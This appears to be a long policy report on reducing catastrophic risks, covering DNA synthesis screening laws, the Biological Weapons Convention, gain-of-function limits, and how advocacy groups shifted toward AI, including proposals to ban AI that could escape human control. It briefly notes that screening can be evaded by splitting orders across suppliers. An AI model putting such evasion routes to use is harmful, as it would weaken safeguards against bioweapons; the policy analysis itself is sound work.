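A researcher who needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares screening to a security check on these orders. The company's software first checks the sequence against a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. It then fills the order, delays it to ask questions,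 or refuses it. If someone copied the gene for a smallpox protein from published data and ordered it, the software should recognize the sequence, and the company would want to know who the customer was and why they wanted it.

A buyer can try to evade the screening software by ordering short fragments from several companies and joining them, so the minimum length that a company must check matters a great deal. AI may also make screening harder by helping people design harmful sequences that do not closely resemble anything in the database.

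The bigger weakness is that screening is mostly voluntary. Many large companies do it, but it costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. If 19 out of 20 sellers screened their orders, an attacker who knew about the twentieth could buy there. About a third of the world's suppliers are in China, so even a perfect American or British law would leave many sellers uncovered.

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory print its own DNA instead of ordering it from a seller. A check when the machine is sold shows who owns it but not what they will make with it later, so the machine itself has to check each job.

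Ord and colleagues wanted DNA sellers to follow stricter guidelines than the industry's own, with the same rules for imported DNA. They were prepared to try self-regulation first and press for a law if it did not cover every seller. Self-regulation was never likely to be enough, because the system fails if even one seller is careless.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The United States has the most detailed rules, but they cover only part of the market. A framework of 2024 made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025, and the White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the policy in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

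Under the policy, anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

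A benchtop machine may run only jobs that verified software has authorized, except for limited offline use. NIST will also try to trick the suppliers and their software to see whether they work as promised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories and companies can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. Closing this gap requires a law, and members of both parties have introduced bills in the Senate and the House. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes the bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, which would require every company selling to American customers to screen orders. NTI now hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that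 has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

The American bills have wide support outside the existential-risk organizations. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, by Nobel laureates, and by leaders of companies that make DNA. The manufacturers' support is significant because they would have to screen the orders and keep the records. The AI companies may prefer a rule that places the burden on others.

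In Britain, screening is still voluntary. The government published guidance in 2024, and in July 2026 it promised to decide within a year whether to make it law. A month later, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, reported, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering legislation. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that customers were legitimate and report any warning signs. But Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, had disbanded the technology department, which led this part of the strategy.

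The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has kept working on the question since *Future Proof*, and in December 2025 it published a cost-benefit analysis of screening. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), officials invited the centre to present the analysis, and it has a seat on the government's advisory panel. The centre therefore has access to the officials who will advise on the decision, but it may not have persuaded them.

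The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. EU laws of this size usually take well over a year to negotiate, so European sellers probably still had no such duty in late 2026. Some may follow American standards first. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies could do so to keep their American customers, without any treaty.

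Mandatory screening would still be a routine reform, because people could go on making, buying and selling DNA.

The main objection is that controls slow research and cost money, and that large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that one standard for everyone would remove the advantage of firms that skip screening and make the checks cheaper through economies of scale. It cites a British cost-benefit analysis, apparently the centre's, as a benchmark. The reply seems right about the checks, because software can clear most orders quickly. It is weaker on penalties, because under the new American policy one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives administrators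 a reason to be much more cautious than the rules require.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The ban therefore depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. Each member must also prohibit these activities within its own territory.

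The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The governments that negotiated it doubted that biological weapons had much military use, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its soil. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, a permanent member, went on to run a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

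The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, is very different from the Biological Weapons Convention, as its budget and staff around 2020 show.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $1.4 million | About $80 million |
| Permanent staff | Three or four | About 500 |
| Regular inspections | None | Yes, at sites that members have declared |
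| If a member suspects cheating | Complaint to the Security Council | It can request a short-notice inspection |

In 2020 Ord asked governments to bring the Biological Weapons Convention into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention by raising its budget to $80 million, increasing its staff to match, and giving it the power to investigate suspected breaches. The money should be easy to find, since the increase would average about $400,000 a year for each of the roughly 190 members. The power to investigate is much harder to secure, because governments have already tried and failed to agree on it.

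From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain facilities, receive visits and accept investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and could expose biodefence work and trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed because they required consensus.

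The Americans had a point that inspections could miss cheats. An inspector can look for tonnes of nerve agent, but a small vial of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, in equipment that also makes vaccines. A few people in a small laboratory would probably escape notice. Inspections would be more useful against large state programmes, such as the Soviet one, because these need buildings, staff and test sites that are hard to explain. Nelson and Lewis expected states to account for a growing share of the danger.

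After testing samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands recently concluded that Russia had poisoned him with the toxin epibatidine. The biological and chemical weapons conventions both cover toxins, and Britain took its findings to both. The chemical convention has its own experts and laboratories to examine such a claim. The biological convention has no inspectors, so other members have to rely largely on the accusers' evidence. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not to look for unused stockpiles.

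In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification on the agenda. By July 2026, according to the British government's progress report, they had provisionally agreed to most of the proposals, though some disputes remained. One proposal would create a body to advise members on scientific advances. This body would be useful, but it would not carry out inspections. The next review conference is in 2027. A single government can block a consensus, as in 2001. The American position may have softened, since President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI, but he gave few details.

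The convention bans biological weapons. Giving it more money, staff and inspectors would be a routine reform, because inspectors would visit only countries that had agreed to admit them. Neither Ord nor the working group has proposed using force against a country that refuses inspection.

### Limits on dangerous research

"Gain-of-function" research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or contagious, often to learn how it might evolve and how to prepare for it. In the best-known examples, Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka adapted bird flu to spread between ferrets. The results might help scientists recognize a dangerous strain in nature, but an accident or malicious use of the results could cause a pandemic.

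The British organizations asked for fairly little. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced *Future Proof*, it listed "increased caution" before such research as a key recommendation, although this was not one of the report's 19 numbered items. Nelson and Lewis suggested "no-undercut" rules, which would presumably stop scientists from taking a project to another funder after one had rejected it as too dangerous. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a witness told a UK Parliament committee that the government had apparently still not made any minister responsible for research that could be misused.

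The United States went much further in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and said that nobody should do such research "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The seven outcomes that bring an experiment under the ban include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or escape vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed a footnote that adds mirror organisms. These are hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognize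 them.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition on such work. For now, the policy restricts only federal funding, so a laboratory with private money can continue, though it would lose federal support for that work. The policy is formally a routine reform, but it has much of the effect of a ban. Officials will also consider how to control privately funded research. If Congress outlawed these experiments for everyone, that would be a prohibition, and nothing else in this part of the organizations' agenda comes as close to one.

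Many microbiologists object. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying that the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather see money spent on safer buildings and better training. The government replies that the policy does not ban developing essential medical products, and that the possible benefits of some experiments are not worth the risk.

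Each side could be right about different experiments, so much depends on which ones officials decide to restrict. Earlier American rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A list is easy to follow but misses new pathogens. A rule about consequences covers them, but scientists often do an experiment because they don't know what will happen. A cautious university may therefore abandon harmless work, and a confident scientist may go ahead with something dangerous. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for reviewers, which would help with both problems.

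### Security agencies and public health

A broader criticism is that treating disease as a security problem brings secrecy, the police and intelligence agencies into public health. The political scientist Stefan Elbe made this argument about HIV in 2006. He accepted that calling the epidemic a security threat could attract money and attention, but warned that it could also shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services. People who fear the authorities may then avoid testing or hide an illness, which makes an outbreak harder to control.

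Britain has moved some way in this direction on biosecurity. A national security fund helps pay to test sewage for pathogens, and a defence laboratory receives almost a third of the £1.83 billion for biosecurity centres. Ord and colleagues wanted a liaison officer to build relationships between scientists, the police and the intelligence agencies. In the United States, verified screening systems will report suspicious DNA orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

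Supporters can reply that a deliberate attack is a crime as well as an outbreak, so health officials cannot deal with it alone. They can also say that publishing every weakness would help an attacker. Many of the measures also help ordinary patients. Someone with severe pneumonia benefits from a diagnosis in seven hours even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus. Not everyone in the field wanted a body run by security officials. CSER and BioRISC's *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* asked for a coordinating body that would develop a civil society network and encourage "collective oversight" of policy and practice.

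These replies justify some cooperation and some secrecy, but they don't settle who may see information about patients. Fourteen British departments and agencies use the Biothreats Radar, a system that tracks outbreaks. The government plans to connect it to new data from clinics and sewage and to add classified data sharing. Elbe's warning has little force here if the clinical data are anonymous and the health agency controls access. It would have much more force if police or intelligence officers could use the system to look up individual patients, in which case the government could address it by publishing rules on which agencies may see which data.

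## How the advice moved toward AI, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the Global Priorities Project published three recommendations for reducing existential risk, none of which concerned AI. In 2025, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were asking governments for little except limits on AI. Some organizations changed their minds, but much of the shift seems to have come from groups that had never worked on any danger but AI and only later began to advise governments.

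### Six general lists

General lists of advice give the fairest measure of the shift, because they could have covered any hazard. The Global Priorities Project's list came first. *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, came second and offered governments 59 options, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019). Ord put 50 proposals in an appendix to his book *The Precipice* in 2020, and he and his colleagues made 19 recommendations in *Future Proof* a year later. Global Catastrophic Risk Policy's *Policy ideas database* (2022) collected proposals from across the field, 257 of them according to a reader's comment on the announcement, *Release of Existential Risk Policy Database*. The most recent list is the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic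 Risks 2026* (2025).

Each recommendation in the table below counts once, under the same hazard as in its source. If the source lists it under a heading such as "research" instead, it counts under the hazard it mentions, or as general if it mentions none. A proposal to study a ban counts as a study, which is a routine reform.

The table uses broader categories for two of the lists. The Cambridge centre's row gives the five "pillars" under which it grouped its 59 options, and the Global Challenges Foundation's row gives the hazards its report covers. This report gives no figures by hazard for the database because its publisher gives full access only on request.

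| List | Unit | AI | Biological | Nuclear and other weapons | Climate and environment | Asteroids, volcanoes, stars | General | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Project, 2017 | 3 recommendations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 routine |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2019 | 5 pillars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 routine |
| Ord, 2020 | 50 proposals | 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 49 routine, 1 prohibition |
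| *Future Proof*, 2021 | 19 recommendations | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 18 routine, 1 prohibition |
| Policy ideas database, 2022 | 257 ideas | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2025 | 5 hazards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |

AI's share rose from nothing in 2017 to 8 per cent in 2020 and 37 per cent in 2021. None of the items assigned a class is a contingent emergency power or an exceptional measure. The shares are only indicative, because the lists have different authors and purposes. The Global Priorities Project wrote for diplomats, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry. Ord wrote for general readers and included many questions for scientists, while *Future Proof* was for British ministers. The Cambridge centre's list has no hazard headings because it covered only how governments could understand the risks, through better forecasting, research and risk management.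 The centre left prevention and response to later publications.

### Why the first list left out AI

The Global Priorities Project included AI among the leading existential risks. Its team started with 107 ideas from workshops and brainstorming, and scored them on how hard they would be to carry out, how much good they would do, and how much money and effort already went to them. The team cut the list to 17, then six, then three. Of the 17, four were about disease, one was about extreme climate change, and 12 could apply to several hazards. The team had excluded ideas that mattered mainly to one research community and not to diplomats, which probably described most practical proposals about AI in 2016.

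The climate recommendation was about solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, usually with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. According to the Global Priorities Project, it is the only known way to lower temperatures quickly and cheaply, so governments may be tempted to use it once warming becomes costly. But if they maintained a very thick layer of particles and then stopped for more than a few months, the planet would warm very fast. The project wanted codes of conduct or regulation for outdoor experiments that might cause harm across borders. It thought rules for computer modelling would be excessive, and took no position on whether governments should already be making rules for deployment.

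The project recommended international pandemic exercises, and its third recommendation was to draw more attention to existential risk. Governments could do this through UN statements, reports, training courses for diplomats, representatives for future generations, or a UN office. The project admitted that reports are often ignored and that a weak office might lead everyone else to stop treating the problem as their responsibility. British officials made the same objection to the idea of a chief risk officer five years later. The project also cautioned against approaches that might alienate researchers and the technology industry, whose help governments would need. A campaign to ban what AI companies see as their main line of research is hard to reconcile with that advice.

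The project also considered a more drastic idea, that governments could make it a crime against humanity to recklessly create a significant risk of human extinction. It decided against recommending this because it would require amending the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which several major powers have not ratified. Ord returned to the idea in 2020 but asked only for an investigation of the possibilities, so his recommendation counts as routine. The only prohibition on his list is a call to restart the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles until it collapsed in 2019.

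### What the counts miss

The number of recommendations about a hazard is a poor guide to how much their author fears it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10 per cent, about three times his figure for engineered pandemics. Yet he made only four proposals about AI, compared with ten about asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, which he thought far less dangerous. Two of the four were for technical research, and the others were to foster international collaboration on safety and to "explore options" for governing advanced AI. In his nuclear proposals he named particular treaties and missiles, so in 2020 he evidently had a much clearer idea of what to ask governments to do about nuclear weapons than about AI.

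AI's share of the proposals rose from 8 per cent in Ord's list to 37 per cent in *Future Proof*, also partly because *Future Proof* concentrated on AI and biosecurity. If Ord's list is limited to AI, biological and general proposals, AI's share becomes four of 22, or 18 per cent, so leaving out other hazards accounts for about a third of the increase. Most of the rest comes from new and more specific proposals, such as tracking AI progress, hiring technical experts and keeping AI out of nuclear command. Ord was the lead author of both lists, a year apart, and there is no sign that he had become much more worried about AI in between.

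AI made up an even larger share of the British list when measured by cost. The AI items with stated costs add up to £37.3 million a year, about 70 per cent of the total, and nearly all of the AI money is for computing.

The word "AI" also covers several different dangers. In 2019 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described the danger as the malicious or accidentally harmful *use* of AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's latest report has a chapter only on AI in military decision-making. The foundation says that faster decisions leave commanders less time to judge, and that the most serious long-term risk comes from connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons. *Future Proof* recommended that Britain promise not to do this. The groups that want a ban are mainly concerned about a different danger, that an AI system could escape human control and kill everyone.

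The foundation nevertheless offers a rare comparison between two reports from one organization. *The Risk Landscape Chart*, a World Academy of Art and Science summary of dozens of reports on global risks, lists the foundation's 2024 edition as covering climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and the interaction of risks. The 2026 edition adds military AI and asteroids. AI is still only one of five hazards, and the opening chapter is about the stability of the Earth's natural systems. In it, Denton, Rockström and colleagues want governments to halve emissions in each decade to 2050 and to write scientific limits on environmental damage into international law. In the report as a whole, the foundation asks for better-connected, more legitimate and more inclusive international cooperation, aims that are too broad to classify.

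### Organizations that changed, and organizations that joined

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the clearest change. Founded in 2000, it first worked on technical research and on building a field of AI safety researchers. It began moving toward policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the shift in early 2024, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The institute had been worried about AI all along, but it changed whom it hoped to persuade.

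Barnett and Scher work in the institute's technical governance team, and their research agenda is a product of this change. They list about 400 research questions, intended mainly for American national security officials and specialists in AI governance. The questions fall under four possible futures: an international halt to the most advanced AI work, an American government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only in the first. They concede that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy". They want governments to build the technical and legal means for a halt before imposing one.

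The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify. Its mission still names AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, but its best-known demands since 2023 have been about AI. Its recent work with the Federation of American Scientists suggests how these subjects are merging. The two organizations held a series of meetings on how AI might affect biosecurity, cyber security, nuclear stability and other fields, and the Federation's *Converging Risks* builds on them. Experts on pathogens or missiles can contribute to such a project while still working on their own subject. But someone counting publications might list the result under AI, and attention to the other hazards would then seem to have declined.

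The same problem affects DNA screening. It was a biosecurity measure in 2021 and still is, but some of its supporters now justify it on the grounds that AI might help someone design a pathogen. The counts in the table depend on which heading a paper puts each proposal under, and a paper can move an old proposal under a more fashionable heading.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has kept its three original subjects. Its *Policy proposals* cover risk management, AI and biosecurity, as *Future Proof* did. It gave evidence on AI to a British review of computing power, published an analysis of DNA screening in December 2025, and still recommends a chief risk officer. These examples are too few to show whether it spends more of its time on AI than it used to, but they show that it hasn't abandoned risk management or biosecurity.

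AI was one of four research areas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in early 2020. The others were biological risks, risks to the global environment, and managing dangerous technologies in general.

New organizations that work only on AI also raise AI's share of the recommendations. ControlAI, for example, has never advised governments on other risks such as volcanoes or pandemics, so it did not shift its focus to AI. Suppose that five general organizations each publish ten recommendations, including two about AI. AI's share is 20 per cent. If two AI-only groups then publish ten recommendations each, the share rises to 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent, even though the first five organizations have not changed their advice.

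The databases may have changed in this way too. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, compiled a separate collection of ideas for AI policy. Its author, Abi Olvera, wrote that the team had added the ideas that were already public to the general database. The number of AI entries there would therefore have grown partly because of better record-keeping.

### Why it happened

Faster progress in AI is the most obvious explanation for this shift, and the timing partly supports it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began its turn to policy the next summer. In 2025 Barnett and Scher thought that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, before anyone knew how to control it. It would make no sense for people who believe this to spend another decade on technical research and say little to governments. But progress since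 2022 cannot explain the seven AI recommendations in *Future Proof*, which appeared more than a year before ChatGPT.

Progress in AI does not seem to fully explain the shift, because people outside the field have moved AI up their lists of risks unevenly. The World Academy of Art and Science reports that the OECD asked government experts in 2024 to identify emerging critical risks, and that AI was not among the resulting 13. The World Economic Forum's survey for 2026 ranked economic confrontation between states first, and AI itself was not in the top five. A 2024 European Commission study, however, named AI surpassing human capabilities as a potentially existential risk. Some of these studies ask about the next few years, so they would understate a danger that their experts expected later. They still suggest that new AI systems had the greatest effect on people who already thought such systems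 might be dangerous.

Funders' priorities are a plausible second cause, but testing this would require data on each large funder's grants by hazard and year, and single grants are a poor substitute. The MacArthur Foundation gave two years of funding to a European project on existential risk as part of its final round of nuclear grants (Kinninmont, 2025). Its departure from the nuclear field fits the idea that money moved away from older dangers, but the project it funded covers nuclear weapons alongside climate change, disease and AI. Open Philanthropy's grant to Global Shield also funded work on all hazards, so neither grant shows that donors pushed an organization toward AI.

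Even complete figures would not show whether donors persuaded organizations to work on AI or organizations that were already worried persuaded donors. Both could also have reacted separately to the same news.

Politicians' interest is a third possible cause, because organizations that advise governments tend to write about whatever ministers are willing to discuss. Covid-19 made ministers receptive to biosecurity and a chief risk officer in 2021. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety, which gave AI specialists an audience they had rarely had. The summit came too late to start the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn to policy, though politicians were already asking about AI by the summer of 2023. The summit seems more likely to explain why groups stayed in policy and why others joined them.

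In 2017 the Global Priorities Project expected such openings to be rare. It observed that international action often follows a traumatic shared event, as the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians followed the Second World War. It feared that, for existential risks, an event alarming enough to prompt action would come too late. In the case of AI, a popular product drew politicians' attention without a disaster.

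The arrival of AI-only groups is the best supported of these explanations because it requires no guess about anyone's motives. Faster AI progress probably explains why those groups entered policy when they did. Together, the two explanations can account for most of the change since 2023, but not for the earlier difference between Ord's list and *Future Proof*.

### The organizations that kept all hazards

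Several groups have resisted specialization. Global Shield and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute deliberately work on many hazards, as does the European Leadership Network project set up with the MacArthur grant. The project's main report, *How to save the world* (Duforest, Yazicioglu and colleagues, 2025), found treaties and international bodies for particular existential risks but no body responsible for them all. It calls for new international coalitions to push governments to act, and it treats nuclear, climate, biological and AI risks as connected.

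Sepasspour made the fullest argument for this approach in 2023. He separates "overarching" policies, such as a national risk assessment, which deal with global catastrophic risk as a whole, from "cross-cutting" ones, which deal with a subject that several risks affect, such as food, health or foreign policy. He thinks governments and experts too often take one risk at a time and so miss measures that would help with many. He asked funders to set aside money for all-hazards work, which would benefit his own organization, Global Shield, but others without that interest had already made part of his argument. The Global Priorities Project, for example, had expected cross-cutting measures to be neglected because they require cooperation between officials who normally work apart.

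The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) gives a practical reason to group hazards. It identifies features that the worst of them share, including effects that spread quickly between sectors, damage to trust and cooperation, and the capacity to overwhelm established emergency services. A government that fixed a weakness in its emergency services would be safer from several of these hazards, including some that nobody had predicted.

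When Ord and his colleagues set aside nuclear weapons and climate change in 2021, they assumed that other people were working on them. That was reasonable for climate change, on which governments negotiate every year, but nuclear weapons could be neglected if donors such as MacArthur leave the field and the newer existential-risk groups work only on AI.

AI specialists answer that older dangers already have treaties and agencies, however imperfect, while AI has no binding global treaty, as Duforest and colleagues also found. An extra adviser may therefore achieve more on AI. They also argue that an all-hazards plan is mostly about surviving and recovering from disasters. Stored food and spare fuel would help after a volcanic eruption but would be of little use against an AI system that had taken control. The 2024 RAND assessment did not cover recovery from AI for much the same reason. Barnett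 and Scher add that the power to restrict AI would reduce other dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

These answers are most convincing to someone who thinks, as Barnett and Scher do, that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe by default. At Ord's estimate of 10 per cent, AI would still deserve the most attention, but other dangers would deserve a good deal too. For someone who put the figure at 0.1 per cent, the main argument for AI-only groups would be that they bring in people and money that would not otherwise go to existential risk. If they do, work on the older hazards makes up a smaller share of the field but keeps its staff and funds. It loses some of them if AI groups hire biosecurity researchers or win grants that would have gone to nuclear work.

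It is harder to get more of ministers' time than to increase a field's budget. If a minister holds one meeting a year on existential risk and uses it to discuss superintelligent AI, that minister will not hear about the food reserve or the pandemic exercise, however many people are still working on them.

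## The Future of Life Institute: from a six-month pause to a ban

The Future of Life Institute makes its demands in open letters, signed by tens of thousands of people, and in policy papers written by its staff. In 2023 its letter went much further than its policy paper. By 2025 the gap had narrowed, because the institute had listed a moratorium on some kinds of AI at the top of its formal advice to the White House.

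### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

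The signatories did not explain how to tell whether one system was more powerful than another. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4 and training weaker systems. The next month, the institute published an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much computing power to train as the next closest model. If that was right, the pause would have held back OpenAI most and given its competitors time to catch up.

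The signatories also asked developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, oversight of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Only one sentence gave governments a part in the pause itself. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". This would temporarily prohibit anyone from training a system above the threshold, although "at least" six months sets no maximum. The signatories named no legal instrument. A legislature would probably have needed months to pass a statute, so a government in a hurry might have used existing emergency powers or claimed powers it lacked. The signatories' precedents, which included human cloning and gain-of-function research, suggest that they had ordinary restrictions in mind.

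By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a few employees of Google's DeepMind. The executive directors of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also signed, which again shows how closely these organizations are connected.

### Seven recommendations without a moratorium

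Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gave governments seven recommendations to follow whether or not the companies paused.

| Recommendation | What it would involve | Compels or forbids? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and certification | Independent approval before a high-risk system goes into use | Yes, developers | Routine reform |
| Control of computing power | A risk assessment before a company gets large amounts of it | Yes, developers and suppliers | Routine reform |
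| National AI agencies | Regulators that can demand impact assessments and act on them | Yes, through their powers | Routine reform |
| Liability | Developers of general-purpose systems pay for harm even if they were not at fault | Yes, developers | Routine reform |
| Protection against leaks | A hidden mark in each model, to help trace who leaked it | Yes, developers | Routine reform |
| Safety research | More public money, and a quarter of the resources of any national AI laboratory | No | Routine reform |
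| Standards for AI content | Ways to identify synthetic media, disclosure of chatbots, and a duty to put users first | Partly | Routine reform |

The institute still argued for the pause, which it thought would "hold the moving target still" while governments caught up. But it left it to the companies to pause and did not repeat the demand that governments impose one. It also conceded that governments might not finish all seven reforms within six months.

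The recommendation to control computing power comes closest to a ban. A company that wanted to train a very large model would first have to assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. Officials would monitor data centres, and software built into the chips could alert them to large unauthorized training runs. The institute referred to a proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several employees of Anthropic for the details of monitoring. If officials never accepted a risk assessment, the scheme would amount to a moratorium, but the institute presented it as a condition that careful companies could meet.

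The certification scheme also set a lower standard of safety. A developer would have to show that it had taken "appropriate measures" against the risks and disclosed those that remained. A system could meet that standard even if nobody would call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) responded to a Senate plan for AI with another set of recommendations. These again covered testing, liability, computing power and watermarks, and added deepfakes and military uses of AI.

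### Advice written for President Trump

The Future of Life Institute sent its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* to the White House in March 2025. Jason Van Beek, who had worked for 20 years for John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, wrote it for a Republican president. He warned of "existential challenges to the presidency", whereas the signatories of the institute's 2023 open letter had asked whether people should risk losing control of "our civilization".

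Van Beek made 11 recommendations, counting each undivided section as one. Two are prohibitions, and the first is a moratorium on developing AI with "the potential to escape human control", including systems that could improve or copy themselves. It has no end date and no test for deciding which systems have this potential. Van Beek did not say which law would allow the president to impose it. The moratorium would be an ordinary prohibition if Congress passed it, but an exceptional measure if a president ordered it without legal authority.

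The other prohibition is on AI capable of superhuman persuasion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, would first investigate such systems. Congress would then let the FTC penalize companies that built or used them, and the government would eventually ban the systems.

The other nine recommendations are routine reforms. One would require developers to build an off-switch into every advanced system. The switch would stop the system automatically if it behaved dangerously and keep it off until a person restarted it. This requirement is separate from any power for ministers to shut systems down. Companies would also have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. Some requests, such as a council of religious leaders to advise on AI, seem chosen to suit the new administration.

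Another routine item would give officials a great deal of control. The government would restrict exports of the most dangerous models, including those that companies give away. The chips that run these models would need regular permission from authorized servers, and would stop working without it or if they left an approved area. Whoever controlled the servers could halt a company's work by withholding permission. Van Beek did not mention court appeals, and the system would be much harder to defend as routine without them.

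### The statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, a date that Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms, the institute launched a statement of a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
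2. "strong public buy-in".

By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, lists signatories who agree on little else, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and an adviser to the Pope also signed.

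Unlike the 2023 pause, this prohibition has no minimum term and might never end. But in 2025 it was narrower, because it would not have affected any AI product then on sale, whereas the pause would have stopped the leading companies from training their next models.

The signatories disagree about whether the proposal is a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If Russell is right, the proposal resembles the licensing of medicines and would be a routine reform. Both readings have the same practical effect until somebody knows how to meet the proposal's conditions.

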